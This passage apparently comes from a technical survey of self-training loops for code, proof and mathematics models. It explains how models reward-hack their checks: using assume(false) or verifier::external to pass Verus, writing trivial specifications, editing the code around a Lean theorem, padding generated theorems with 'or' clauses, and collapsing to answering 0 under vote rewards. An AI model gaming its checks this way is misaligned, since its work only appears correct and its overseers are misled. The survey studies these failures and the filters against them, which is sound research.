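Verification languages also let a programmer state conditions that the verifier accepts without proof. While working on a difficult proof, a programmer may write `assume(P)` to check whether the rest of the proof would succeed if P were true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so after `assume(false)` the verifier can prove every postcondition. A Verus function that returns its input unchanged after `assume(false)` passes verification against even the complete sorting specification.

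The Verus annotation `#[verifier::external]` has the same effect because it exempts code from checking. An option that permits infinite loops is just as useful for cheating, since a program that never returns can't return a wrong result. In all these cases, the flaw is in how the code is checked against the specification, which may itself be perfect.

### AlphaVerus

In late 2024 there were fewer than ten public repositories of Verus code, far too few to teach a model the language. Dafny, an older language, had more public code. Aggarwal and colleagues built a four-stage loop in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B translated Dafny programs into Verus and used its successes to translate more. They used 562 DafnyBench programs that need proof annotations to verify.

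1. *Exploration.* The model reads a Dafny program and some example translations, and writes 256 candidates. Verus checks them all.
2. *Tree search.* If no candidate verifies, the model repairs the ones with valid syntax, guided by Verus's error messages. The search favours candidates with a high score, (verified functions − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) / all functions. A candidate with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.63.
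3. *Critique.* Filters discard translations that verify for the wrong reasons.
4. *Update.* The surviving translations and repairs join a pool, and the loop draws random examples from this pool for the next round's prompts.

The loop never changed the model's weights. It changed only the examples in the prompt, and that was enough for cheating to spread.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran the loop on 100 DafnyBench programs without the critique stage. At first only one translation contained `assume(false)`, but it verified and so became an example for later rounds. The model soon used the statement in all its programs, and the number of correct translations levelled off while the number of verified ones kept rising. A correct translation needs a new proof for each program, but one with `assume(false)` verifies whenever the syntax is right. Each copy that enters the pool also makes further copies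 more likely.

Banning the statement did not end the problem. The model went on to write trivial specifications, leave small gaps in translated ones, and use a rarer debugging statement that allows infinite loops. Aggarwal and colleagues settled on three filters.

The simplest check is a list of string rules that rejects any program containing `assume(false)`, `#[verifier::external]` or a trivial precondition. These rules are reliable and take little compute, but they catch only known tricks.

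A comparison model then judges whether the preconditions and postconditions of the Verus translation match those of the Dafny original. The loop samples 32 judgements and rejects the translation if enough of them are negative. The prompt allows added limits on input size because Verus, unlike Dafny, requires proof that numbers will not overflow. For example, limiting a Fibonacci function's input to 47 is reasonable, but limiting it to 5 is not.

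The most original filter is the *exploit model*, which receives only the translated specification and tries to satisfy it without performing the intended task. It makes 32 attempts, usually one to five lines long and often returning a constant. If any attempt verifies, the loop discards the translation and saves the exploit as an example for later attacks. One example in the prompt is a function meant to compute a power of 2, with the postcondition `result == result`, which any number satisfies. Returning an empty list would similarly satisfy the sorting specification that requires only order. By the end, the loop had stored 579 exploits and accepted 247 translations.

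This filter makes mistakes in both directions. It can throw out a good specification whose correct solution happens to be short, such as returning the larger of two numbers. It can also miss a specification that is precise but wrong, and there is one among the translations that Aggarwal and colleagues print as examples. The Dafny original defines R(0) = 0 and, for larger n,

R(n) = R(n − 1) − n if R(n − 1) > n, and R(n − 1) + n otherwise.

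The Verus translation requires the result n(n + 1)/2, which would equal R(n) only if the subtraction never happened. The formula matches R(n) up to n = 3, but R(4) is 2 and the formula gives 10. No constant satisfies the formula for every n, so an exploit model that searches for constant answers would not catch the error, but the comparison model should have.

The final evaluation used specifications that people had written for HumanEval and MBPP, not the translated ones, and the researchers removed prompt examples that resembled the test problem. Llama solved 32.9% of the HumanEval functions when given examples from the loop, 256 attempts and a tree search. It solved 11.8% with a few ordinary examples and 256 attempts. On MBPP the figures were 65.7% and 26.9%. The improvement was therefore real, even though at least one accepted translation was wrong.

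Reinforcement learning can spread the same sort of trick through the weights. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Meituan describes training a model to write Lean proofs. Around the 80th training step, the share of proofs that passed shot up. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to stay unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, including helper definitions and the commands that control how Lean reads the file. The team wrote a stricter check, went back to step 80 and trained again. It then compared the two models on 1,024 training problems:

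| Checks passed | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Surrounding code also free of known tricks | 27.9% | 48.7% |

By the original standard, the repaired run looked almost 30 points worse. It produced nearly twice as many valid proofs.

### Propose, Solve, Verify

A year after AlphaVerus, an overlapping group at Carnegie Mellon University added a proposer, which writes new specifications. Wilf and colleagues argue that unreliable tests had held back self-play on code, and that a sound verifier gives a "non-exploitable training signal". Their loop starts from 274 specifications produced by the AlphaVerus pipeline and generates thousands more.

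The solver, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, makes ten attempts at each specification. The loop labels the specification easy if at least eight attempts verify, medium if two to seven do, hard if one does and impossible if none do. The proposer sees twelve labelled specifications, three from each group, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. The loop then fine-tunes the original solver on at most one verified solution per specification and repeats the cycle with the new solver. Wilf and colleagues chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning because Verus rejects some correct programs, and they did not want to penalise the model for those.

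The loop filters out new specifications that are duplicates or do not compile. To check compilation, it attaches a dummy body containing `assume(false)` and tells Verus to trust it. Only 47.7% of the unique specifications passed. The check saves computing time, but a specification with the postcondition `result == result` would pass. Wilf and colleagues describe no filter for trivial specifications, and nothing like the exploit model from AlphaVerus.

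The difficulty labels offer some protection, since almost any attempt to solve an empty specification verifies and the loop therefore labels it easy. But a quarter of the requests are for easy specifications, and the proposer controls difficulty only loosely. The average solve rate was 55% for specifications meant to be easy and 36% for those meant to be hard. An easy specification also stays in the pool, and its solution is added to the training data.

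The omission matters less here than it would have in AlphaVerus, where a weak specification lets in translations that don't do what the original program did. Here the proposer invents its own tasks, so there is no original to match. If a specification requires only an ordered list, an empty list is a correct answer. Such an exercise is useless for training, like the puzzle that every string solved, but it does not teach the solver that broken code satisfies a good specification. The starting specifications had also passed the AlphaVerus filters, so the proposer's first examples were mostly sound.

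To measure the result, Wilf and colleagues gave the trained model specifications that it had not trained on. The table shows how often a single attempt verified:

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with AlphaVerus examples, no training | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on the starting specifications only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Training on proposed specifications too | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| The same, but keeping solutions that failed to verify | 11.3% | 7.8% |

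New specifications more than doubled the score on MBPP, but this gain disappeared without the verifier. Raising the number of specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 lifted the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0% but left HumanEval at about 14%. The experiments do not show how many of the proposed specifications were trivial or whether removing the trivial ones would have helped.

The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 times comes from a different experiment, in which the loop started from the MBPP specifications themselves, without solutions. The model reached 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for training without new specifications. The ratio is so large partly because that baseline had fallen below the 6.5% from prompting alone.

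### Weak specifications as a reward

Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on weak specifications. The tasks were APPS programming problems translated into Dafny. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. The reward function blocked the obvious tricks by giving nothing to programs that altered the specification or used statements such as `assume false`.

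The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because the reward includes partial credit, a score of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at the peak. Tan then read the model's answers to five of the tasks. One task was to solve a packing problem, but its only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model returned 0. Another was to calculate the area of farmland left after building roads. Its specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called that function.

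Both programs satisfy their specifications, and the held-out tasks could not expose the problem because their specifications had the same defects. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the gain came from defective specifications. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 score every Dafny task in the wider benchmark for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty. Only 1,149 of 2,334 passed, including 196 of the 677 from APPS. Some failed only because they were too easy, so these counts are a rough guide to the quality of the data. On the filtered tasks, a new run that let the model repair its programs after seeing error messages raised the share that verified from 9.7% to 31.1%.

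The pressure toward weak specifications is even stronger when the model is rewarded for the specifications it writes. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model trained to write Dafny specifications for existing code exploited the reward for verification by writing weak ones. This is hard to escape because, as *SpecRL* (2026) explains, a vacuous specification that verifies scores higher than a serious attempt that fails, so training moves the model away from serious attempts before it has learned to make them work. *SpecRL* therefore gives zero reward for `ensures true`, `requires false` and any use of `assume`, but a rule of this kind would not catch a weak postcondition such as `result >= 0`.

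### Lean theorems that miss the problem

Mathematical training data in Lean has a similar weak point. People write most problems in English, and a model translates them into formal statements, a step called *autoformalization*. Lean checks the proof of the statement but not the translation. *FormaRL* (2025) trained a translator by rewarding it when its output had valid syntax and a second model judged that the meaning was preserved. Without the second model's check, the translator quickly learned to give the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem.

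Mistranslation can make a statement false, too hard or too easy. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found both kinds of error, those that make statements harder or impossible to prove and those that make them easier, in widely used Lean test sets. After they corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one prover's score on them rose from 0 to 3. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a test set, but not in a self-training loop, because the loop drops statements that nobody can prove and keeps the ones that are too easy.

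*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) shows this selection in competition problems with a single answer. Its method puts two different answers into the same formal statement and tries to prove both versions. If both proofs pass, the statement cannot be a faithful translation. Across statements from several translation models, at least one answer was provable in 46% of cases, and two were provable in 5.4%. So about 12% of the statements that a loop would have accepted were demonstrably wrong, compared with 5.4% of the whole set. The true share is probably higher, since the method misses statements that are too easy but still admit only one answer. For statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the method flagged 1.8% of the problems.

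Expert review does not remove such errors either. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that people formalised and reviewed by hand. AI models then audited the formalisations and found mistakes in 11. According to the same paper, FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

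Contradictory assumptions are the hardest errors to see, and they have the same effect as `requires false`. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A model's translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language looked faithful, but two of the assumptions could not both be true. The researchers now test for this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the same proof again. If it still passes, the proof did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

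## Task generators that drift to useless problems

A theorem can have consistent assumptions, a faithful statement and a valid proof and still be useless as practice, as 7 × 8 = 56 is for a model that can already multiply. Loops that train the proposer mostly reward it for difficulty, but a task can be difficult without teaching the solver anything.

### A reward for difficulty

An untrained proposer writes whatever tasks its prompt elicits. Some are impossible and others too easy, and the easy share grows as the solver improves. The direct way to reward tasks that help the solver learn is to train a copy of the solver on them and measure its improvement, as a method called SOAR does. This takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for comparison, and each step of the loop needed 16 extra training runs. Most loops use the solve rate s instead, which takes far less compute.

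The task generator's usual reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's solve rate on the task, or zero if s is 0 or 1. Tasks that the solver never or always solves teach it little, and among the rest, a lower solve rate suggests that it has more left to learn.

The solve rate is only an estimate from a few attempts. If each of k attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

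(1 − p) − (1 − p)^k.

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second removes the cases where all k attempts fail, which would otherwise receive the full reward of 1. With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, for tasks the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

Nothing in the formula depends on why the solver fails. Suppose the solver can do one step of routine arithmetic correctly 90% of the time, and the proposer simply strings such steps together:

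| Routine steps in the task | Chance of solving it | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.41 |
| 13 | 25% | 0.65 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.10 |

A task that requires one new idea also earns the proposer 0.65 if the solver finds the idea in a quarter of its attempts. The reward therefore doesn't favor such a task over 13 steps of arithmetic, which are much easier to write.

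### Absolute Zero

The best-known loop with this reward comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*. One model plays both roles, and all its tasks concern a Python program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, with the input [3, 1, 3] and the output [1, 3]. The loop can turn this into three types of task:

- *Deduction*: given the program and the input, predict the output.
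- *Abduction*: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so [1, 3] is also correct.
- *Induction*: given some inputs with their outputs and a short message from the proposer, write the program. Python then tests it on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. The loop accepts the task if the program runs without an error and returns something, avoids certain packages that could harm the system, and gives the same output when run twice. These checks for execution, safety and determinism ensure that the task has a definite answer, but not that it is worth solving. The loop's only starting example, a function that returns its input unchanged, would pass all three.

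A valid task enters the pool even if it earns the proposer no reward. The loop later shows tasks from the pool to the proposer as examples and uses them to fill incomplete training batches, so a trivial task can keep influencing training.

The loop nevertheless raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model from 40.2% to 50.4% on a combined average of coding and mathematics benchmarks, without training on any human-written tasks. Most of the benefit seems to come from training the solver. In an experiment with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size, the full loop raised the average from 39.8% to 46.8%, while training only the solver raised it to 45.4%. *CompassPlay* later repeated the comparison with the coding model. Training the proposer on difficulty raised the coding average from 55.0% to 56.9%, but the mathematics average was 47.7% with it and 48.0% without it. *CompassPlay*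 ran the solver-only version just once, so the mathematics difference means little.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make the tasks harder by requiring new programs to use earlier ones. Given an earlier program g, the proposer often wrote a program that just returned g(x), which met the requirement without adding difficulty. The researchers dropped the idea. Extra rewards for complicated code and for code unlike the earlier examples made no significant difference.

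### Self-Guided Self-Play

A proposer may need a long run to learn what its reward favours. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in Lean for millions of generated proofs, far longer than most earlier experiments. They aimed to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, which other researchers had translated automatically from mathematics problems. Bailey and colleagues had first removed easy targets and ones that appeared false. The solver and proposer both started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model trained to write Lean proofs.

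In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target still unsolved, the proposer writes a related but simpler theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of any theorem with a solve rate of at most 50%.

The proposer's reward is the product of two scores, R_solve × R_guide. R_solve is the usual difficulty reward, except that it is also zero for the easiest 30% of theorems in each batch. R_guide comes from a third copy of the model, the *Guide*, which judges whether the new theorem is a useful step towards its target. The Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. Its score is

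R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

or zero if complexity is 3 or 4.

For example, suppose the solver proves each of two new theorems in two of eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75 for both. One is directly useful (relevance 4), with a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. The Guide gives it 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, for a total reward of 5.25. The other is equally relevant, but its conclusion is a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". Its complexity is 4, so its total reward is 0. Without the Guide, both would earn 0.75.

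When Bailey and colleagues ran the loop without the Guide, the proposer drifted to theorems of the second sort. The share of its conclusions containing an "or" rose to more than 80%, compared with less than 10% for the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. In one published comparison, both proposers started from the same unsolved problem about the sides of a triangle. The one trained with the Guide wrote a version that assumed an ordering of the side lengths, a natural step in a proof by cases, while the one trained without it wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

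The appeal of "or" is probably that it makes a theorem harder to prove without adding any mathematics. Suppose x is greater than 2, and the solver has to prove that

x² = 5, or x < 1, or x + 1 > 3.

The last alternative follows immediately, and proving it proves the whole statement. With twenty longer alternatives, a solver will sometimes try to prove the wrong one and fail, which lowers the solve rate and raises the proposer's reward.

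The verifier accepted only valid proofs, so better proof checking could not have helped. A count of verified training data would have been misleading. After about four million generations, the proposer without the Guide began to produce far more theorems that the solver could learn to prove, yet the solver proved fewer of the targets.

### Which part of the method matters

The researchers compared several versions of the loop by the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. They also fitted a curve to each version's progress to estimate where it would level off.

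| Version | How the proposer works | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Sees an unsolved target; trained on difficulty and the Guide's score | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Sees an unsolved target; trained on difficulty only | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Sees an unsolved target; never trained | Fewer than without the Guide, but more than with no proposer |
| Unconditioned | Sees no target; trained on difficulty only | No better than with no proposer |
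| No proposer | Solver trains on the targets alone | Ceiling 7% below the full method |

A frozen proposer cannot drift, but it also cannot adapt as the solver improves. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen proposer wrote, and the supply of useful ones shrank. The unconditioned proposer produced plenty of theorems at the right difficulty, but they did not help the solver with the targets.

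The unconditioned and no-Guide versions share the same reward but differ in whether the proposer sees a target. Seeing a target therefore accounts for most of the method's advantage over having no proposer. Even with its long chains of "or", the no-Guide version did much better than training on the targets alone.

The Guide's own contribution is harder to establish. The fitted ceilings differ by 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems. Bailey and colleagues repeated the full method's fit on 100 random halves of the data, and the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. They advise caution about any difference smaller than that. The gap is larger, but both ceilings are uncertain. If each has an independent error of 1.1 points, their difference has an error of √(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Leaving out the last 30% of the run also lowered the full method's ceiling by 1.6%.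 Resampling one run cannot show how much a second run would differ.

The measured results, which do not depend on the fitted curve, also favour the Guide. At every point in training, the full method had proved more targets than the version without the Guide. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a running total that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The Guide probably helps, but these experiments do not establish by how much.

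The collapse into "or" clauses is too large to be noise. But the Guide's success in preventing it is less impressive than it looks, because Bailey and colleagues wrote the scoring rules after noting flaws in theorems generated during a long trial run. The rules give zero to theorems with long chains of unrelated alternatives, so the absence of such theorems mainly shows that the proposer optimized its reward. Useless theorems of a kind the rules do not cover could still spread. The Guide also stays fixed while the other two models train, and the researchers expect that harder problems will require training the Guide too.

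They also report that the full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the solver-only run never solved. This figure overstates the method's advantage, because the method had twice as many generations and, as in Schröder's first exam, was tested on problems selected because the comparison model had failed them.

A proposer can also lose its reward even if its tasks are good. When the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, its attempts at a given theorem became nearly identical, so they tended to pass or fail together. Most solve rates were then 0 or 1, and the proposer gets no reward for either. The proposer stopped learning, and the loop did no better than CISPO without a proposer. The main runs avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of the harder theorems, which kept its attempts varied.

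### Harder questions with less reliable answers

Lean and Python give every accepted task a definite answer. Mathematics questions in ordinary English have no such check, and in Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, the solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. The proposer, which they call the Challenger, writes a question and the solver answers it ten times. If a is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer earns

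1 − 2|a − ½|,

minus a penalty for repeating itself. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

Answers may disagree because the question is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or makes no sense. Even for a good question, the most common answer becomes less reliable as the difficulty rises. In R-Zero, the training data got worse while the proposer produced the kind of questions it was rewarded for. VentureBeat reported that the share of correct training answers, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the same figures and a similar fall, from 72% to 61%, in VisPlay, a loop that generates questions about images.

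Huang and colleagues tracked the solver's average score on outside mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

All three models improved quickly and then lost some of the gain, with the largest model declining last. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that in a separate run of the 4B model, the score had dropped to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost exactly where it began.

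### Questions that only look different

Li and colleagues attribute much of this decline to repetition. R-Zero has a repetition penalty, and removing it lowered the 4B model's score by more than three points. But the penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch. It fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. But when GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, it judged that the share of duplicates had risen from 71% to 84%.

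The proposer could avoid the penalty by repeating questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty ignored, or by changing the story around a problem. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about vehicles and their wheels, but both lead to the same pair of equations.

R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and compares new ones with them by solution method rather than wording. A code model translates each question into a short program with generic variable names, so a question about chickens and one about vehicles produce nearly the same code if they are solved the same way. A second model turns each program into a list of numbers, and the proposer loses reward when the list for a new question is close to others in the batch or in memory. To limit forgetting, about 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds.

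With these changes, the 4B model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. The share of duplicates fell only from 59% to 53%.

Like R-Zero, R-Diverse takes the solver's most common answer as correct. Its steady improvement suggests that repetition, more than wrong answers, caused R-Zero's decline. The evidence is indirect, because a different mix of questions may also change how often the most common answer is right.

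### Rewarding tasks for where they move the solver

The Guide and the repetition penalties correct a difficulty reward. *CompassPlay* replaces that reward with an estimate of how much a task would help the solver on problems the developer cares about.

Training on a task moves the solver's parameters in some direction, given by a *gradient*. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and let g_ref be the average gradient for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed task improves the solver's loss on the reference problems (a measure of how poorly it predicts their solutions) by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. This number also grows with the length of g, so a task could score well just by having a large gradient. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards only the agreement in direction:

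cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

A difficulty reward can score two tasks equally even when training on only one of them would help with the reference problems. For example, if a solver has a 25% solve rate on each of two tasks, both would earn 0.75 for difficulty. If the solver has two parameters, the reference gradient is (1, 0), and the tasks' gradients are (3, 4) and (0, 5), then their cosines with the reference gradient are 0.6 and 0, so only the first task would help.

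*CompassPlay* tested this reward in an Absolute Zero loop, using 32 human-written mathematics problems as the reference. Averaged over three runs, it beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain is more convincing, because the mathematics scores varied by almost three points between runs and only *CompassPlay* had mathematics problems to guide its training. Computing the gradients also takes time. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, *CompassPlay* led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

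The new reward could also be gamed. In a Lean test, the researchers used the 3,323 targets from Self-Guided Self-Play, but showed the proposer a target that the solver had already proved and took the gradient of that proof as the reference. The easiest way to match this gradient was to repeat the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies of the theorem in the prompt, each with valid proofs. In an audit of an earlier round, 77.5% were identical to it once the researchers had standardised the names.

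Multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the proposal and the original, kept copies below 0.5% from the 60th round onwards. The corrected version had solved 2,031 target theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method had only one run, so the difference of 21 theorems is weak evidence. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty. The version that mostly copied wasted most of its proposals, but it was still about three theorems ahead of the difficulty reward on average.

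A reward that could encourage padding does not always produce it. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer works in a simulated environment, such as a set of phone apps, and carries out each task itself before passing it to the solver. It earns a bonus for each intermediate step it marks as a subtask, which would seem to encourage pointless steps. During training on the simulated apps, the average number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3. But the proposer took about as many steps as one trained without the bonus, and a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task. Liu and colleagues had blocked the easiest form of padding by giving no bonus for a subtask that repeated another's effect in similar words. The solver trained with subtasks succeeded on 59.7% of the environment's own human-written tasks, compared with 45.8% for the one trained without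 them. Part of that gain comes from the solver's reward, since subtasks also let it earn partial credit for unfinished work.

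## Rewards based on the model's own agreement or judgement

Some loops have no external check on the answers. R-Zero relies on a vote among the solver's own attempts, and other loops have the model read its answers and accept or reject them. Neither method needs an answer key, but both base the reward on the model that training is changing.

### The majority-vote reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the simplest version. The model answers a question n times, and each answer y earns

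r(y) = 1 if y matches the most common of the n answers, and 0 otherwise.

As with generated tests, agreement is useful when the model's mistakes are spread across many different wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 10%, the right answer nearly always wins a vote among 32 attempts, and training on the reward makes the model give it more often. But training reinforces a wrong answer if that is the most common one.

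The average reward on a question equals the share of attempts that give the most common answer, so it measures consistency. A model that always gives the same answer to a question earns the maximum reward of 1, whether or not the answer is right. A model could therefore earn the maximum on every question by learning to solve them all, or by answering "1" to everything.

The usual training methods also punish disagreement more harshly as agreement grows. Many of them subtract the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. If a share v of the attempts agree with the majority, each gets a weight of √((1 − v)/v) in the update, and each dissenting attempt gets −√(v/(1 − v)). When 15 of 16 attempts agree, the weights are about 0.26 and −3.87. If the lone dissenter is correct, the update strongly penalizes the right answer. *JURY-RL*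 (2026) identifies this imbalance as a cause of collapse, because it makes the model's answers less and less varied.

That explains why a model settles on one answer per question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes its use of the same answer for all questions to the parameters they share. Rewarding an answer to one question makes it more likely on others, where it has a better chance of winning the vote. The paper proposes leaving the final answer out of the update, so that the reward changes only the reasoning before it.

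### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra training in mathematics, on three sets of competition problems and tested it on three others. With each training set, voting roughly doubled the model's average accuracy at its peak. On two of the training sets, voting did as well as training with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with correct answers, and it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps. It then collapsed, at the same point as the reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from the starting model's. After 1,200 steps the model answered every question with 1 and a few stray words. For example, its whole response to a question about perfect squares was "espionage" and a boxed 1. Training on the easier MATH problems also led to a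 collapse, after more than two passes through the data.

A model's reasoning can sometimes stay coherent even when its final answers are wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another question asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. The model correctly derived τ₀/k, but again answered 0. All the attempts agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

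*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar response, in which a vote-trained model calculates 109 + 33 = 142 and in the next sentence gives the value as 0. The vote compares only final answers, so a model can reach the maximum reward without changing its reasoning. The working in each of these responses is competent physics or arithmetic, but the pattern is obvious when you compare the final answers to different questions.

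How soon collapse occurs depends on the model and the data. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical training, improved steadily with voting. They also tried rewarding *self-certainty*, which measures how strongly the model favours particular next words over all others. This reward led to collapse in every setting, including with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

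### Ways to delay the collapse

A small set of labelled problems is enough to detect when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, with its correct answers, and found that accuracy on it peaked at nearly the same step as on the test sets. They also trained a model on fixed labels, which came from a single round of voting by the untrained model. Training stayed stable and worked about as well as using votes from the current model.

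Their other remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. They could select these questions without an answer key by keeping those with the strongest majorities. This prevented collapse over three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. But the average reward quickly rose to around 0.9, which left little to learn from, and the researchers warn that longer training could still end in collapse.

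In *SeRL* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a model starts from 500 human-written problems, writes new ones in the same style and rewards its own answers by majority vote. Like R-Zero, *SeRL* drops questions with very large or very small majorities. The paper reports that removing this filter led to reward hacking. With the filter, a three-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 47.6% to 52.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark over three rounds. One round of training on 7,500 human-written problems with correct answers gave 49.7%.

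Zhang and colleagues change where the votes come from. In one variant, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to one wording serves as the label for the other. In a second variant, the labels come from a *teacher*, a copy of the model that changes slowly. At each step the teacher's parameters move towards the current model's, by 1% of the difference at the start of training and 0.01% at the end. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems:

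| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 4.6% |
| Vote on the same question | 64.1% | 73.4% | 9.2% |
| Vote on a rephrased question | 75.9% | 73.8% | 10.6% |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 14.3% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 20.6% |

The large gains on GSM8K probably come partly from changes in answer format, since the untrained model already solved 71% of the harder MATH500 problems. On the two harder sets, the teacher did better than the other votes but much worse than the correct answers.

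Rephrasing did not prevent collapse on DAPO, which is unsurprising because a model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to both wordings. The teacher makes collapse harder to reach, because a student that starts to answer 0 gets no reward for it until most of the teacher's answers are also 0. But the teacher does not make the collapsed state less rewarding, since a teacher and student that both always answered 0 would still get the full reward.

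### The model as its own judge

A judge is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer and decides, without seeing the correct answer, whether to accept the proposed one. It can assess any kind of text, so it suits many more tasks than voting, which needs short final answers that a program can compare.

Fang and colleagues compared the two rewards. Their Llama model trained on votes improved to 52.6% on MATH-500, while one trained on its own judgements fell from 47.6% to 32.7% over three rounds. The second model also used a different training method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A third model, trained on such pairs using the correct answers, also got worse, but only to 42.5%.

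*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) isolates the judge's effect. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged them itself. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring a short answer format that suppressed its reasoning. After two rounds, Zhou scored the model on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems against the correct answers, which neither the model nor the judge ever saw.

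The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

If a is the solver's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false-positive rate), then

pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

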